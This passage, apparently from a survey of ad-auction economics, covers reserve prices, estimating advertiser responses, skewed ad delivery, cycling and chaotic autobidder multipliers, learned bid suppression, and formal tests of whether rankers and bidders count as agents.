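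An operator can weaken the incentive by basing each advertiser's reserve on other advertisers' bids. This works well when many similar advertisers compete, but badly when one advertiser values the showing far more than the rest, which is when a reserve could add the most revenue.

Live experiments show that reserve prices can raise revenue. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2023) reports a large field experiment that Yahoo engineers ran on search ads. A randomly selected treatment group got reserves based on the theory of optimal auctions, and the control group kept the old reserves (paper quoted in the blog post *Reserve prices in ad auctions*, 2010). Revenue rose substantially, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the theory is useful, but higher revenue doesn't show whether advertisers were bidding their true values.

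*Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports a field experiment at a major publisher in which reserve prices raised revenue by 35% compared with no reserve. The paper also reports signs that advertisers need a minimum number of showings to reach enough people. Such advertisers may respond to a reserve by bidding more, so past bids alone would be a poor guide to the best reserve.

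*A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii, 2016) compares two ways to apply reserves that differ between advertisers. Suppose A bids $1.00 with a reserve of $1.20, and B bids $0.80 with a reserve of $0.50. A "lazy" auction picks A as the winner, then sells nothing because A's bid is below A's reserve. An "eager" auction removes A first and sells to B for $0.50. Eager reserves create more value, but the best ones are very hard to compute, and simple A/B tests of them give wrong answers. One likely reason is that the effect of A's reserve depends on B's, so the results of testing each separately can't be added together.

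### Estimating how advertisers will respond

A more general problem with A/B tests of auctions is that, although an operator can easily assign users to different versions at random, each auction involves several advertisers, and an advertiser's bid may apply to both versions. Bottou and colleagues think it is probably impossible to control for users and advertisers simultaneously. Reweighting the Bing logs doesn't solve the problem, because the method holds advertisers' bids fixed.

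Bottou and colleagues therefore propose a method for small changes. They assume the advertisers were in equilibrium when the operator collected the data, meaning that none could have gained by changing only its own bid. The operator then estimates how far a small change would move that equilibrium.

In a simplified case, a single advertiser pays its own bid for each click and gets 100 clicks a day for every dollar by which its bid exceeds $0.20. At a bid of $0.60, it gets 40 clicks a day for $24. Raising the bid by one cent would bring one more click and raise the total cost by about $1.00. If the advertiser has chosen its best bid, it must value a click at about $1.00, because otherwise it would have bid more or less.

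Now the operator considers raising the threshold to $0.22. If the advertiser kept its old bid, it would get 38 clicks and pay $22.80, so the operator would lose $1.20. But an advertiser that values a click at $1.00 would do best by bidding $0.61. It would get 39 clicks and pay $23.79, so the operator would lose only $0.21. An estimate based on the old bid would overstate the loss almost sixfold.

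In general,

change in revenue = direct effect + sum over advertisers of (revenue effect of the bid × change in the bid).

With many advertisers, each one's best bid depends on the others' bids, so the operator has to solve for all the bid changes together. It can estimate the effect of slightly higher or lower bids from small random variations in the auction, like those Bing applied to its reserve prices.

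The result is reliable only if advertisers have settled on their best bids. The operator would infer the wrong values for advertisers who rarely revise their bids or who overbid to gather data. The method is also unsuitable for large changes, which could bring in new advertisers or drive others away.

### Who sees a neutrally targeted ad

An auction that learns click rates also affects which users see an ad. Suppose an advertiser bids $1.00 a click to show a job ad to any adult in a city. The model predicts a click rate of 2% for men and 1.6% for women, so the ad's score is $20 per thousand showings to men and $16 per thousand to women. If the best rival score is equally likely to be anywhere between $10 and $30, the ad wins 50% of auctions for men and 30% of those for women. With equal numbers of auctions for each, men get 62.5% of the showings, even though the advertiser didn't ask to favor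 them.

The model can produce this skew without data on anyone's sex, because it can base its predictions on browsing history or followed accounts, which differ on average between men and women. Skew can also arise when the predictions are the same for everyone. If the predicted CTR were 2% for everyone but the best rival score for women ranged from $14 to $34, because other advertisers paid more to reach them, the ad would again win 50% of the auctions for men and 30% for women. Correcting the click model would not remove this second kind of skew.

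If the estimate for women is too low, the system shows them the ad less often and so gets less of the data that could correct the estimate, as in lock-in. An outsider can look for skewed delivery by running two different ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and comparing who sees each one.

Skewed delivery can also mislead an advertiser about its own ads. Suppose an advertiser tests two equally good texts. Younger users click on either text 4% of the time and older users 2%. If the delivery system shows the first text to an audience that is 80% younger users and the second to one that is 80% older users, the first gets a click rate of 3.6% and the second 2.4%. The first looks 50% better, but the difference comes entirely from the audience.

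Randomly splitting the target audience in two beforehand doesn't solve this, because the delivery system still chooses who sees the ad within each half. The same problem could affect the pairs of ads that Meta used to train AdLlama's reward model. If Meta's system showed the two texts in a pair to different kinds of people within their shared target audience, the reward model may have learned partly from differences between the readers rather than between the texts. To compare the texts themselves, the platform would have to choose the person first, without regard to which text it might show, and then pick the text at random.

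## What happens when automated bidders learn against each other

Programs bidding on behalf of advertisers were already reacting to one another in 2002, when Overture, later part of Yahoo, sold search ads in first-price auctions. The winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid, so an advertiser gains by bidding no more than it needs to win. That amount depends on its rivals' bids, which are also changing.

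### Sawtooth bids in early search auctions

*Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) illustrates the result with two advertisers. A click is worth $0.60 to the first and $0.80 to the second. When the first bids $0.60, the second takes the top spot with $0.61. The first can't profitably win it back, so it drops to the minimum bid of $0.05, which still buys second place. The second then needs only $0.06 to stay on top. The first answers with $0.07, and they outbid each other a cent at a time until the price is back at $0.61.

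Overture offered a program that adjusted an advertiser's bids automatically. It raised the bid in one-cent steps to reach the best affordable position, and lowered it whenever a smaller bid would hold the same position. When two advertisers used such programs, their bids formed a sawtooth pattern of slow climbs and sudden drops. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this pattern for most keywords, most of the time, in a record of every bid from 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets between June 2002 and June 2003.

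During the cycles, the advertiser who values the top spot most is missing from it about half the time. The cycles can also reduce the operator's revenue. With only one slot, the price in the example would climb evenly from $0.05 to $0.60 and average about $0.33, while a second-price auction with truthful bids would bring in $0.60. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimate that an auction designed to make truthful bidding optimal would have raised revenue by 7% to 9% for keywords with at least ten bidders, but averaged over all keywords, the same calculation gives about a third less revenue than Overture earned. Both estimates are lower bounds, because they took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its true value, which may be too low.

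Google and Yahoo later used versions of the second-price rule, under which an advertiser's own bid doesn't set its price, but the top ad kept changing. In spring 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten search terms about every seven minutes. The median stay at the top was only 14 minutes on both search engines, so changes in the value of a click were probably not the cause. They had no bid data for 2005, so they couldn't rule out a technical explanation. *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* uses detailed bidding records from two leading search engines. Its statistical model also suggests that bids move in cycles, and its theory shows that cycles can occur under both first- and second-price rules.

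### From a target to a bid

A modern autobidder usually works towards a total instead of a position on the page. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers, describe the common products. An advertiser may ask for as many clicks as a daily budget will buy, or for as many sales as possible at an average cost below some limit. The second request is a return-on-spend target, a minimum value per unit of money spent:

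total value ≥ target × total spend.

Advertisers can check such a target against their own sales and bills. Checking whether a program had maximised their profit would be much harder, because that depends on auctions in which it bid too low to win.

*Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) divides the autobidder's work into predicting what each showing of an ad is worth, forecasting competition and prices, and choosing bids. Suppose an advertiser will pay up to $2 per sale on average, and a click has a 3% chance of leading to a sale. The click is then worth $0.06. The autobidder multiplies each value by the same number, called the bid multiplier, so a multiplier of 1.2 gives a bid of $0.072. If the auction is second-price and each showing is a tiny part of the total, no other way of bidding gets more value while keeping the average cost per sale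 within $2.

The best multiplier is often above 1, which means bidding more than a showing is worth. Suppose showings A and B are worth $1 each, the highest rival bids are $0.50 for A and $1.40 for B, and total spend can't exceed total value. With a multiplier of 1, the autobidder wins only A and gets $1 of value for $0.50. With a multiplier of 1.5, it wins both and gets $2.00 of value for $1.90, which still meets the target. An advertiser maximising profit would refuse B, but the autobidder is maximising value, so it uses the surplus from A to cover the $0.40 loss on B.

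To find the right multiplier, the autobidder needs only the difference between value and spend, called the slack. In each round,

new multiplier = old multiplier + η × (value − spend),

where the learning rate η sets the size of the steps. Thermostats and other control systems work in a similar way. With η = 0.1, the multiplier in the example rises by 0.05 a round while the autobidder wins only A, and by 0.01 a round once it also wins B.

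A third showing, C, is also worth $1 but has a rival bid of $1.60. When the multiplier passes 1.6, the autobidder wins all three showings for $3.50, the slack is −$0.50, and the multiplier falls by 0.05. The multiplier then takes five rounds to climb back. The autobidder therefore wins C about one round in six, and its value and spend both average about $2.17 per round.

This balance arises because the slack in each round is proportional to the change in the multiplier. The total slack over many rounds therefore depends only on where the multiplier started and ended. If the multiplier stays within fixed limits, average value can fall short of average spend by only a very small amount in the long run, however much the multiplier moves in between, so an advertiser who looks only at monthly totals might never notice that it is cycling.

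### When multipliers settle and when they circle

The rival bids in that example were fixed, but in a real auction they may come from other autobidders. Raising one multiplier raises the prices that other autobidders pay, which reduces their slack and eventually their multipliers. Paes Leme and colleagues model these reactions with differential equations in which item values stay fixed and multipliers adjust continuously. They prove that the multipliers of two autobidders always settle if each showing is a tiny part of the total, both multipliers start above 1, and neither grows without limit.

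Settling doesn't guarantee a good outcome or a unique one. Suppose advertiser A values one showing at $2 and another at $1, while advertiser B values them the other way round. If both multipliers are 2, each advertiser wins its favourite and pays $2 for it, because the other bids 2 × $1. Slack is zero, so the multipliers stay where they are. But if A's multiplier starts at 2.1, B pays $2.10 for something worth $2. B's multiplier falls, A's favourite becomes cheaper, and A's multiplier rises. In the end A wins both showings, paying $3 for $3 of value, and B wins neither. If B's multiplier had started slightly higher instead, the market would have reached the reverse outcome, which is also stable.

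With three autobidders, the multipliers may never settle. Suppose A's bid sets the price of the showing most valuable to B, B's bid does the same for C, and C's does the same for A. If A's multiplier rises, B pays more and its multiplier falls. C then pays less and its multiplier rises, which makes A pay more and brings A's multiplier down. That fall sets off the opposite changes, which bring A's multiplier back up. In the simulations, three randomly chosen starting points all led to the same repeating cycle.

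Whether the multipliers cycle depends on the number of autobidders in the ring. With four, a rise in A's multiplier ends up lowering A's price, so the rise reinforces itself and the market locks into high and low multipliers that alternate around the ring. With five, the multipliers cycle again. Paes Leme and colleagues borrowed this idea from the repressilator, a ring of genes in which each gene suppresses the next.

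They then linked three rings of three autobidders and got quasiperiodic motion, which combines cycles whose periods have no common multiple. For example, if one clock chimes every hour and another every √2 hours, they can chime together at most once. The combined pattern never exactly repeats, but anyone who knows both clocks can predict it far ahead.

Paes Leme and colleagues prove that autobidders bidding on suitable sets of items can reproduce any logical circuit, with a high multiplier standing for 1 and a low one for 0. If three autobidders are arranged in a ring and each must take the opposite value to the next, no set of values works for all three, so their multipliers keep switching. Finding a stable outcome in a large market can be extremely hard, because it can require solving an extremely hard logical puzzle.

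Under first-price rules, the same autobidders all move to a multiplier of 1. Each showing they win costs the multiplier times its value, so slack is negative above 1 and positive below it, whatever rivals do. This stability depends on using the same multiplier for all showings, which may not be the best strategy in a first-price auction. An autobidder that varied its multiplier to undercut particular rivals could bring back Overture's sawtooth.

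### Chaos from large steps

Chaos is harder to predict than quasiperiodic motion because tiny differences in the starting point grow until they dominate. In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) look for chaos both in autobidders that adjust in separate steps and in ones that adjust continuously.

Their simplest market is the one with two advertisers and two showings worth $2 and $1. Both autobidders start with the same multiplier, *m*, and so always stay equal. Each wins its favourite at a price of *m* dollars and then updates by

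next *m* = *m* × e^(η × (2 − *m*)).

The multiplier stops changing at 2. Close to 2, each update multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − 2η, so the learning rate decides what happens:

| Learning rate η | Distance from 2 after one update | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 times as large | Settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 times as large, on the other side | Overshoots, then settles at 2 |
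| 1.1 | 1.2 times as large, on the other side | Alternates between about 1 and 3 |
| 1.5 | 2 times as large, on the other side | No repeating pattern |

Chaos needs a large learning rate here because it comes from overshooting. With η = 1.5, a multiplier that starts at 1 moves to 4.48, then 0.11, 1.85 and 2.32. One round of results causes such a large correction that the autobidder goes from bidding more than four times what a showing is worth to bidding about a ninth of it. With small steps, the multiplier settles before this can happen. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that chaos exists in this market at learning rates of about 1.61 and above, though their plots show irregular movement at 1.5.

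This example is fragile. An autobidder with a multiplier below 1 passes up showings that cost less than they're worth, so a well-designed one would never use such a multiplier. Anagnostides and colleagues report that with a floor of 1, the chaos disappears and the multipliers simply alternate between two values. The autobidders also have to start exactly equal, or one may end up winning both showings. Real autobidders probably take much smaller steps. The survey by Aggarwal and colleagues gives a usual step for a related budget-control rule of about one divided by the square root of the number of auctions, which is 0.01 for 10,000 auctions.

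In the two-advertiser market, chaos leaves average value and revenue at their normal level of $4 a round because the swings cancel out. In another of the paper's markets, a single autobidder faces many showings with different fixed reserve prices. At high learning rates its multiplier also becomes chaotic, but average value and revenue fall well below the level they reach when the multiplier settles.

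### A chaotic circuit built from bids

If multipliers adjust continuously, they can't overshoot in this way, so any chaos must come from how the autobidders affect one another. Proving chaos in continuous systems is notoriously hard, so Anagnostides and colleagues design a market that imitates Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit already known to be chaotic. Two voltages and a current describe the circuit's state. They influence one another in proportion to their size, except that one component's response to its own voltage, drawn as a graph, is a bent line of three straight segments.

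The imitation represents each of the three quantities by an autobidder's multiplier, rescaled to stay between 1.1 and 1.9. When one quantity is meant to push another down, their two autobidders compete for a showing that the second always wins at a price set by the first. If the first multiplier rises, the second autobidder pays more and has less slack.

In Chua's circuit some quantities also push others up, and competition for a showing can't do this directly. The researchers solve the problem with an extra autobidder whose multiplier stays close to 3 minus the original. It wins a showing at a price set by the original autobidder, so its slack falls when the original multiplier rises. Other showings with fixed reserve prices make its multiplier change at the rate

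λ × (3 − original multiplier − extra multiplier),

where λ is a large number. If the original is at 1.4, the extra multiplier quickly moves to about 1.6. A push down from the extra autobidder then works like a push up from the original. More showings, with carefully chosen reserve prices, reproduce the bent line.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that autobidders can imitate the circuit's equations to any desired accuracy, but they have only numerical evidence that the imitation is itself chaotic. With λ = 100, they estimate a Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby paths separate, of about 0.14, which means a small difference doubles about every five units of the model's time. They also checked a geometric condition for chaos numerically, but didn't carry out a computer-assisted proof like the one an earlier researcher had completed for the original circuit.

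Unlike the two-advertiser example, this construction keeps every multiplier above 1 and needs no large steps. But it needs a specially designed set of showings, values and reserve prices that never change. It shows that the rules of a second-price auction with autobidders don't prevent chaos, but it is little evidence of how often real markets are chaotic. Neither Anagnostides and colleagues nor Paes Leme and colleagues measure multipliers in a real market. Real values also change with the time of day and the season, which would make it hard to tell a chaotic market from one merely reacting to outside events.

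Even an ordinary cycle could mislead an operator. Bottou and colleagues' method for predicting how advertisers will respond to a small change assumes that their bids have settled. If multipliers are cycling, an estimate based on Monday's bids may differ from one based on Thursday's, even though no advertiser has changed its target.

### A guarantee that doesn't need convergence

A market can allocate ads fairly well without settling. To measure how well, economists use liquid welfare, the most that all advertisers together would be willing to pay for the ads they receive:

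liquid welfare = sum over advertisers of the smaller of (budget) and (value ÷ return-on-spend target).

If an advertiser gets $300 of value from its ads and requires at least $2 of value for each dollar it spends, it would pay up to $150. But if its budget is $100, it adds only $100 to liquid welfare. Ordinary welfare would count the full $300, even though the advertiser could never have spent enough to show that it valued the ads that much.

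Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, study autobidders that spread a budget over many auctions. Each bids

value ÷ (1 + μ),

and raises μ when it spends more than its target for the auction and lowers it, though never below zero, when it spends less. With $1,000 for 10,000 auctions, the target is $0.10 an auction. The researchers prove that if all autobidders follow this rule, liquid welfare over the whole period is at least half of what the best possible allocation would achieve on average. The result holds for first-price, second-price and several other auctions, and the multipliers don't have to converge.

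The factor of a half is easiest to understand in a second-price market that has settled. An advertiser that uses up its budget already adds as much as it can to liquid welfare. An advertiser with money left over bids its full value, so it loses a showing only if the winner pays at least that value. The shortfall from the best possible liquid welfare is therefore no greater than the operator's revenue. Revenue can't exceed actual liquid welfare, because no advertiser pays more than it is willing to, so the best possible total is at most twice the actual one.

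Autobidders with return-on-spend targets can come close to this limit. If the two advertisers in the earlier example valued their favourites at $10 instead of $2, one could still end up with both showings. The total value would then be $11, which is 55% of the best possible $20. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar guarantee of one half for autobidders that maximise value under both a budget and a return target.

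The guarantee is therefore no weaker for a market that never settles, since a half is also the worst case for a second-price market that has settled. But the guarantee applies only to particular update rules, and the chaotic market with low average value shows that a badly tuned rule can do much worse than a well-tuned one. A half is also a low floor, because a market could lose half its potential value every day and still satisfy the theorem. And liquid welfare counts only what advertisers would pay, so it doesn't account for users or for how fairly the showings are divided among advertisers.

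Gaitonde and colleagues also simulated autobidders on data from Bing's ad auctions. When all the autobidders learned at once, each soon did almost as well as it would have with the best fixed multiplier. Autobidders that used Adam, a training method for neural networks, did better on that measure but produced less liquid welfare. If the same is true in live markets, advertisers who each pick the best method for themselves could leave advertisers as a whole worse off.

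### Learners that end up bidding low

Automated bidders may also settle on bids that are good for them and bad for the seller. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, let two programs bid against each other for an item worth $1 to both. The programs could bid from $0.05 to $0.95 in steps of $0.05. Each used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps one estimate of long-run profit for each possible bid and updates it after using that bid:

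new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × (profit now + γ × highest estimate for any bid).

Here *a* sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and γ is the discount factor. The programs usually chose the bid with the highest estimate and sometimes tried another at random, which they did less often over time. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each.

In second-price auctions, the programs learned to bid the maximum, as standard theory predicts for a single auction. Theory predicts the same bid in first-price auctions, but the average bid was $0.24, so the seller lost about three quarters of the revenue that competitive bidding would have brought.

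Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several explanations and found that the main one was how a winner adjusts its bid after the two programs' bids diverge. Suppose both bid $0.20 in a first-price auction for an item worth $1 to each. Each wins half the time and earns $0.40 on average. If one raises its bid to $0.60, it wins every time but still earns $0.40, whereas at $0.25 it earns $0.75. The winner therefore learns to bid just above its rival. The loser tries other bids, and when the two next bid the same amount, that amount is likely to be low. In a second-price auction, the winner pays $0.20 whether it bids $0.25 or $0.95, so it doesn't learn to bid lower, and the two programs tend to match at higher bids.

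The low bids depended on what the programs could observe. In the first set of experiments, each program learned only from the bid it had made, so its estimates for other bids went out of date. If both have been bidding $0.30 and one moves to $0.40, the other soon moves up too. But each still has a high estimate for $0.30 from when both were bidding it, so they tend to drift back.

Banchio and Skrzypacz then told both programs the lowest bid that would have won each auction. With this feedback, a program can calculate what every other bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once. When the rival bids $0.40, a bid of $0.30 would have earned nothing, so the program sharply lowers its estimate for $0.30 and doesn't return to that bid. Bids rose to the competitive level because the programs used the information to correct outdated estimates. Economists usually expect more information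 to have the opposite effect and help a cartel, because members can catch a rival that breaks their agreement. Google began telling buyers the lowest bid that would have won in 2019, when it moved its Ad Manager auctions for display ads to first-price rules.

It is debatable whether these low bids amount to collusion. A human cartel survives by punishing members who bid too high. The Q-learners keep no record of past auctions apart from their profit estimates, so they can't follow a rule such as "bid high tomorrow if my rival bid high today". *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) instead uses the term "bid suppression", which describes the low bids without assuming a cause. The distinction matters legally because antitrust rules generally require evidence of an agreement.

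### Whether other algorithms do the same

The main objection to this experiment is that advertisers' bidding software rarely chooses from a table of 19 bids. Paes Leme and colleagues cite several studies in which other learning algorithms that also bid for profit reach the competitive outcome in standard auctions. The autobidders in their own study, which aim for a return-on-spend target, bid their full value under first-price rules.

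The theory Rawat reviews is mixed. Douglas and colleagues proved in 2024 that bandit algorithms without randomness always reach collusive outcomes in repeated games, while lasting random exploration prevents this. Bertrand and colleagues proved in 2025 that Q-learners that remember the previous round come to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Random exploration doesn't reliably prevent collusion among Q-learners, since Banchio and Skrzypacz found the same low bids even when exploration never stopped.

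Rawat compared the main kinds of software directly. The March 2026 version of the study reports six sets of simulations that vary the auction rules, the number of bidders and the settings of the algorithms together:

| Bidding software | Rule that earns the seller more | Effect of more bidders, as a share of average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, constant values | Almost no difference | 11% |
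| Q-learning, varying values | Second-price, slightly | 12% |
| Contextual bandits | Second-price | Up to 29% |
| Budget pacing | First-price | 18% to 27% |

The first row seems to contradict Banchio and Skrzypacz, perhaps partly because Rawat averages over many settings, including some where the programs update their estimates for all bids at once, which restored competition in the earlier experiment. The last row matters most for ad markets, because most of their bidding software paces budgets instead of learning a value for each bid. An operator that abandoned first-price auctions because of the Q-learning result could therefore lose revenue.

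Rawat's results also come from simulations. Most auction data are private, so outsiders can rarely see which algorithm placed a bid or what the advertiser was willing to pay. The Overture records are unusual because they show the bids, but the programs that placed those bids were much simpler than today's.

In an auction log, a budget-pacing autobidder that lowers its bids to make its money last all day can look the same as two Q-learners settling on $0.24, so low bids alone don't establish suppression. The cause matters because second-price rules may help with the learners but reduce revenue from the pacers. An operator could try to separate the two by raising the budgets of some randomly chosen advertisers at its own expense. Autobidders that had been rationing money should then bid more, while Q-learners that had settled on low bids should keep bidding the same amount.

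## Formal tests of agency applied to rankers and bidders

One accurate description of an autobidder is that it raises its bid multiplier when value exceeds spend and lowers it when spend exceeds value. Another is that it tries to win as much as possible without missing the advertiser's target. Researchers have proposed several formal tests of when the second kind of description, in terms of aims, is justified, and the tests give conflicting results for some of the systems that run feeds and ad markets.

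### The intentional stance

Most of these tests start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as if it were a rational agent and predicting that it will act on its beliefs to get what it desires. Taking the physical stance means predicting its behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of. In Dennett's view, talk of goals is justified when it helps with prediction, whether or not anyone has found a mind inside the machine.

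*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Daniel Dennett's examples. Physics explains a falling stone better than saying that it wants to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can choose moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

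A click ranker is more like AlphaGo's network than like a thermostat. Nobody could predict a user's feed by reading the ranker's parameters, but we can predict much of it by assuming that the ranker shows the posts the user is most likely to click.

### Would the system adapt if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a causal test in which a system is, roughly, an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

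"Discovering Agents" uses as its main example a mouse between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chooses only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If the cheese is instead on the left 90% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left.

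The test separates ordinary variables from mechanism variables. The ordinary ones are the mouse's move, the square where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable that governs how it depends on its causes: respectively, the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping, and the chance that the cheese is on the right. The experimenter changes one of the two chances, holds the other fixed, and checks whether the decision rule changes. The experimenter's change must last many rounds so that the mouse can learn about it.

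Two further checks show what the adaptation is for. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse should stop responding to how slippery the floor is, because position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. If its choices no longer affect where it ends up, it should stop responding to where the cheese is. A system that keeps responding in this second case isn't adapting for the sake of its effects.

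Kenton and colleagues also apply the idea to a thermostat. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. The same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but a frozen policy would not change.

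### Frozen and retrained click models

The simplest experiment for a ranker is to change which posts users click. Suppose users who preferred angry headlines start clicking calm ones, and continue for weeks. A frozen click model keeps the same parameters, so it fails the test. It passes only if the system is defined to include the engineers, who would probably notice the fall in clicks and train a new model.

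This result is more complicated if the model takes the user's recent activity as input, because it will then soon show more calm headlines even though it is frozen. If the policy is the rule that turns a history into a feed, it hasn't changed. But when Kenton and colleagues analyse a bandit, they treat the results of earlier rounds as an influence on its current policy. If an analyst treats a user's history the same way, even a frozen model has a policy that adapts to that user.

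A ranker that retrains every day passes this test more clearly. The new clicks enter the log, and within days the model scores calm headlines higher. To pass, the system must be defined to include the log and the training process, and the ranker needs some exploration to detect the change.

A second experiment changes the ranker's effect on later tastes without changing immediate click rates. In the earlier two-visit example, users click item X 50% of the time and item Y 40% of the time, but seeing Y once raises Y's click rate to 90%. Now suppose seeing Y no longer has this effect, so its click rate stays at 40%. A click predictor that uses each user's viewing history shows X on the first visit in both cases, because X has the higher immediate click rate. Retraining changes only what it shows to people who have already seen Y, whose tastes no longer depend on the choice it is making. The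 ranker has therefore adapted to immediate clicks but not to its own effect on later tastes.

The result can differ if the model has no record of what users have seen, because it learns one average click rate for Y over both visits. If earlier rankers showed Y to a random 5% of users on each visit, the average is about 41% and X still ranks first. If they showed it to a random 50%, the average is 52.5% and the retrained model shows Y even to new users. Without the after-effect, Y's average would have been 40% in both logs. So what this ranker shows new users depends on how Y changes people, although its training counts only immediate clicks.

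Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the redesign from *Agent Incentives*, which rewards a recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. If the predictions come from a model trained on past users' clicks, a change in how people react to content also changes the predictions, and therefore the recommendations. They say this can count as goal-directed influence on users. The problem doesn't arise if the predictions come from a different procedure, but the original diagram doesn't show which procedure is meant. Tom Everitt is an author of both papers, so he is partly correcting his own earlier work.

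However, averaging picks up only some after-effects. Suppose users normally click X 50% of the time, while item Z gets clicked 40% of the time but raises X's rate to 90% on the next visit. Showing Z and then X gets an average of 1.3 clicks, compared with 1.0 for showing X twice. But the extra clicks are credited to X, so a click predictor never learns to show Z first. The ranker's sensitivity to Y is therefore weak evidence that it pursues clicks over the long run.

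### Reinforcement learning and autobidders

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over both visits responds to the second experiment as an agent would. It shows Y first when Y has its after-effect and X first when it doesn't. It also learns to show Z before X. But it has to wait for the later clicks and train on them, so how quickly it adapts depends on its horizon, which is probably days rather than months for YouTube's system.

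The boundary again has to include training, because the deployed policy adapts only through further training. If the operator trains the recommender in a simulator, the boundary also has to include fitting the simulator to user data, because a change in real users has no effect on the policy until someone does this with new data.

Autobidders are harder to classify. If rivals raise their bids, the autobidder lowers its multiplier at the next update, without any retraining. The multiplier is the rule that turns values into bids, so the autobidder appears to pass the test for agency.

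But a simple autobidder has the thermostat's weakness. If a software change made it divide values by the multiplier instead of multiplying them, an overspending autobidder would still lower its multiplier. Lowering it from 2 to 1.6 would raise its bid on a $1 showing from $0.50 to about $0.63, so it would overspend more and lower the multiplier again. The update rule is built on the assumption that a lower multiplier means lower bids, and nothing in the rule can correct that assumption.

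It also fails the check on whether its choices matter, because the multiplier would still rise and fall with the slack if the operator ignored bids, assigned showings at random and charged for them anyway. An autobidder could pass both checks if it estimated from its own records how bids affect spend and then calculated the best multiplier. So some autobidders resemble thermostats, and others are closer to the mouse.

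| System | What the experimenter changes | What responds | How fast | Boundary needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen click model | Which headlines users click | Feeds, through users' histories, but not the scoring rule | The rule never changes | Model and the engineers who replace it |
| Ranker retrained daily | Which headlines users click | The scoring rule, given some exploration | Within days | Model, log and training process |
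| Ranker retrained daily | Whether seeing Y raises later interest in it | Choices for people who have seen Y, but usually not the choice to show it first | Within days | Also the staff who choose between versions by long-run results |
| Recommender trained by reinforcement learning | Whether seeing Y raises later interest in it | The choice to show Y first | After the later clicks arrive and training runs again | Policy, log and training process |
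| Autobidder with a simple update rule | How much rivals bid | The multiplier | At the next update | Autobidder and its designers, because alone it fails the further checks |

An operator could train a copy of its system on an altered log instead of running the second experiment, which would require changing how users respond. It would match users who were similar on their first visit and swap their second visits at random. This keeps the immediate clicks but breaks the link between what a person saw and what that person did later. If the copy makes different choices for new users, the original was using that link. The swap would also distinguish long-run learning from averaging, because the ranker that averages Y's clicks over both visits would have the same clicks in its log and so wouldn't change.

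### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues look only at what a system does, not at whether it would adapt. They compare two kinds of explanation. A "device" is a rule that links inputs to outputs. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes the best action for it, with some unknown rate of mistakes. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = *G* ÷ (*G* + *D*),

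where *G* is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible goals, and *D* is its probability averaged over the possible devices.

The test used an object moving around a grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was hundreds of millions of times more probable than the agent explanation. When it went straight to one balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times more probable. The agent explanation was also more probable when the object took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. Neither explanation fit 100 random moves well, and the device explanation had a probability of 92%.

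The answer depends heavily on which devices are on the list. Suppose a ranker chooses one of four topics for each of 20 users and always picks the topic with the most expected clicks. With clicks as the only possible goal, the formula for agents gives *G* = 1/21. If a device is a table with one entry for each topic the user last clicked, and each of the four entries applies to five users, *D* is about one in ten million, and the odds are about 470,000 to 1 in favour of an agent. But if the ranker's picks also always matched the topic the user had last clicked, and that one-line rule is the only device on the list, the rule explains the choices equally well. *D* is then also 1/21, and the probability of an agent falls to 50%.

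An auditor applying the test to a live ranker would need to know all the candidates for each request as well as the winner. The auditor would also need to know how users would have responded to the other candidates, which click logs don't record, to work out which choice best served each goal.

A frozen click model can easily count as an agent by this test, as AlphaGo's network does, although it fails the causal test. Kenton and colleagues object that a test based only on actual behaviour may also count things as agents when they are optimal by accident, such as the rock in the pipe. They add that the method works poorly when a system has few possible actions, because any rule for choosing between two options is short.

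### Measuring how well a goal predicts choices

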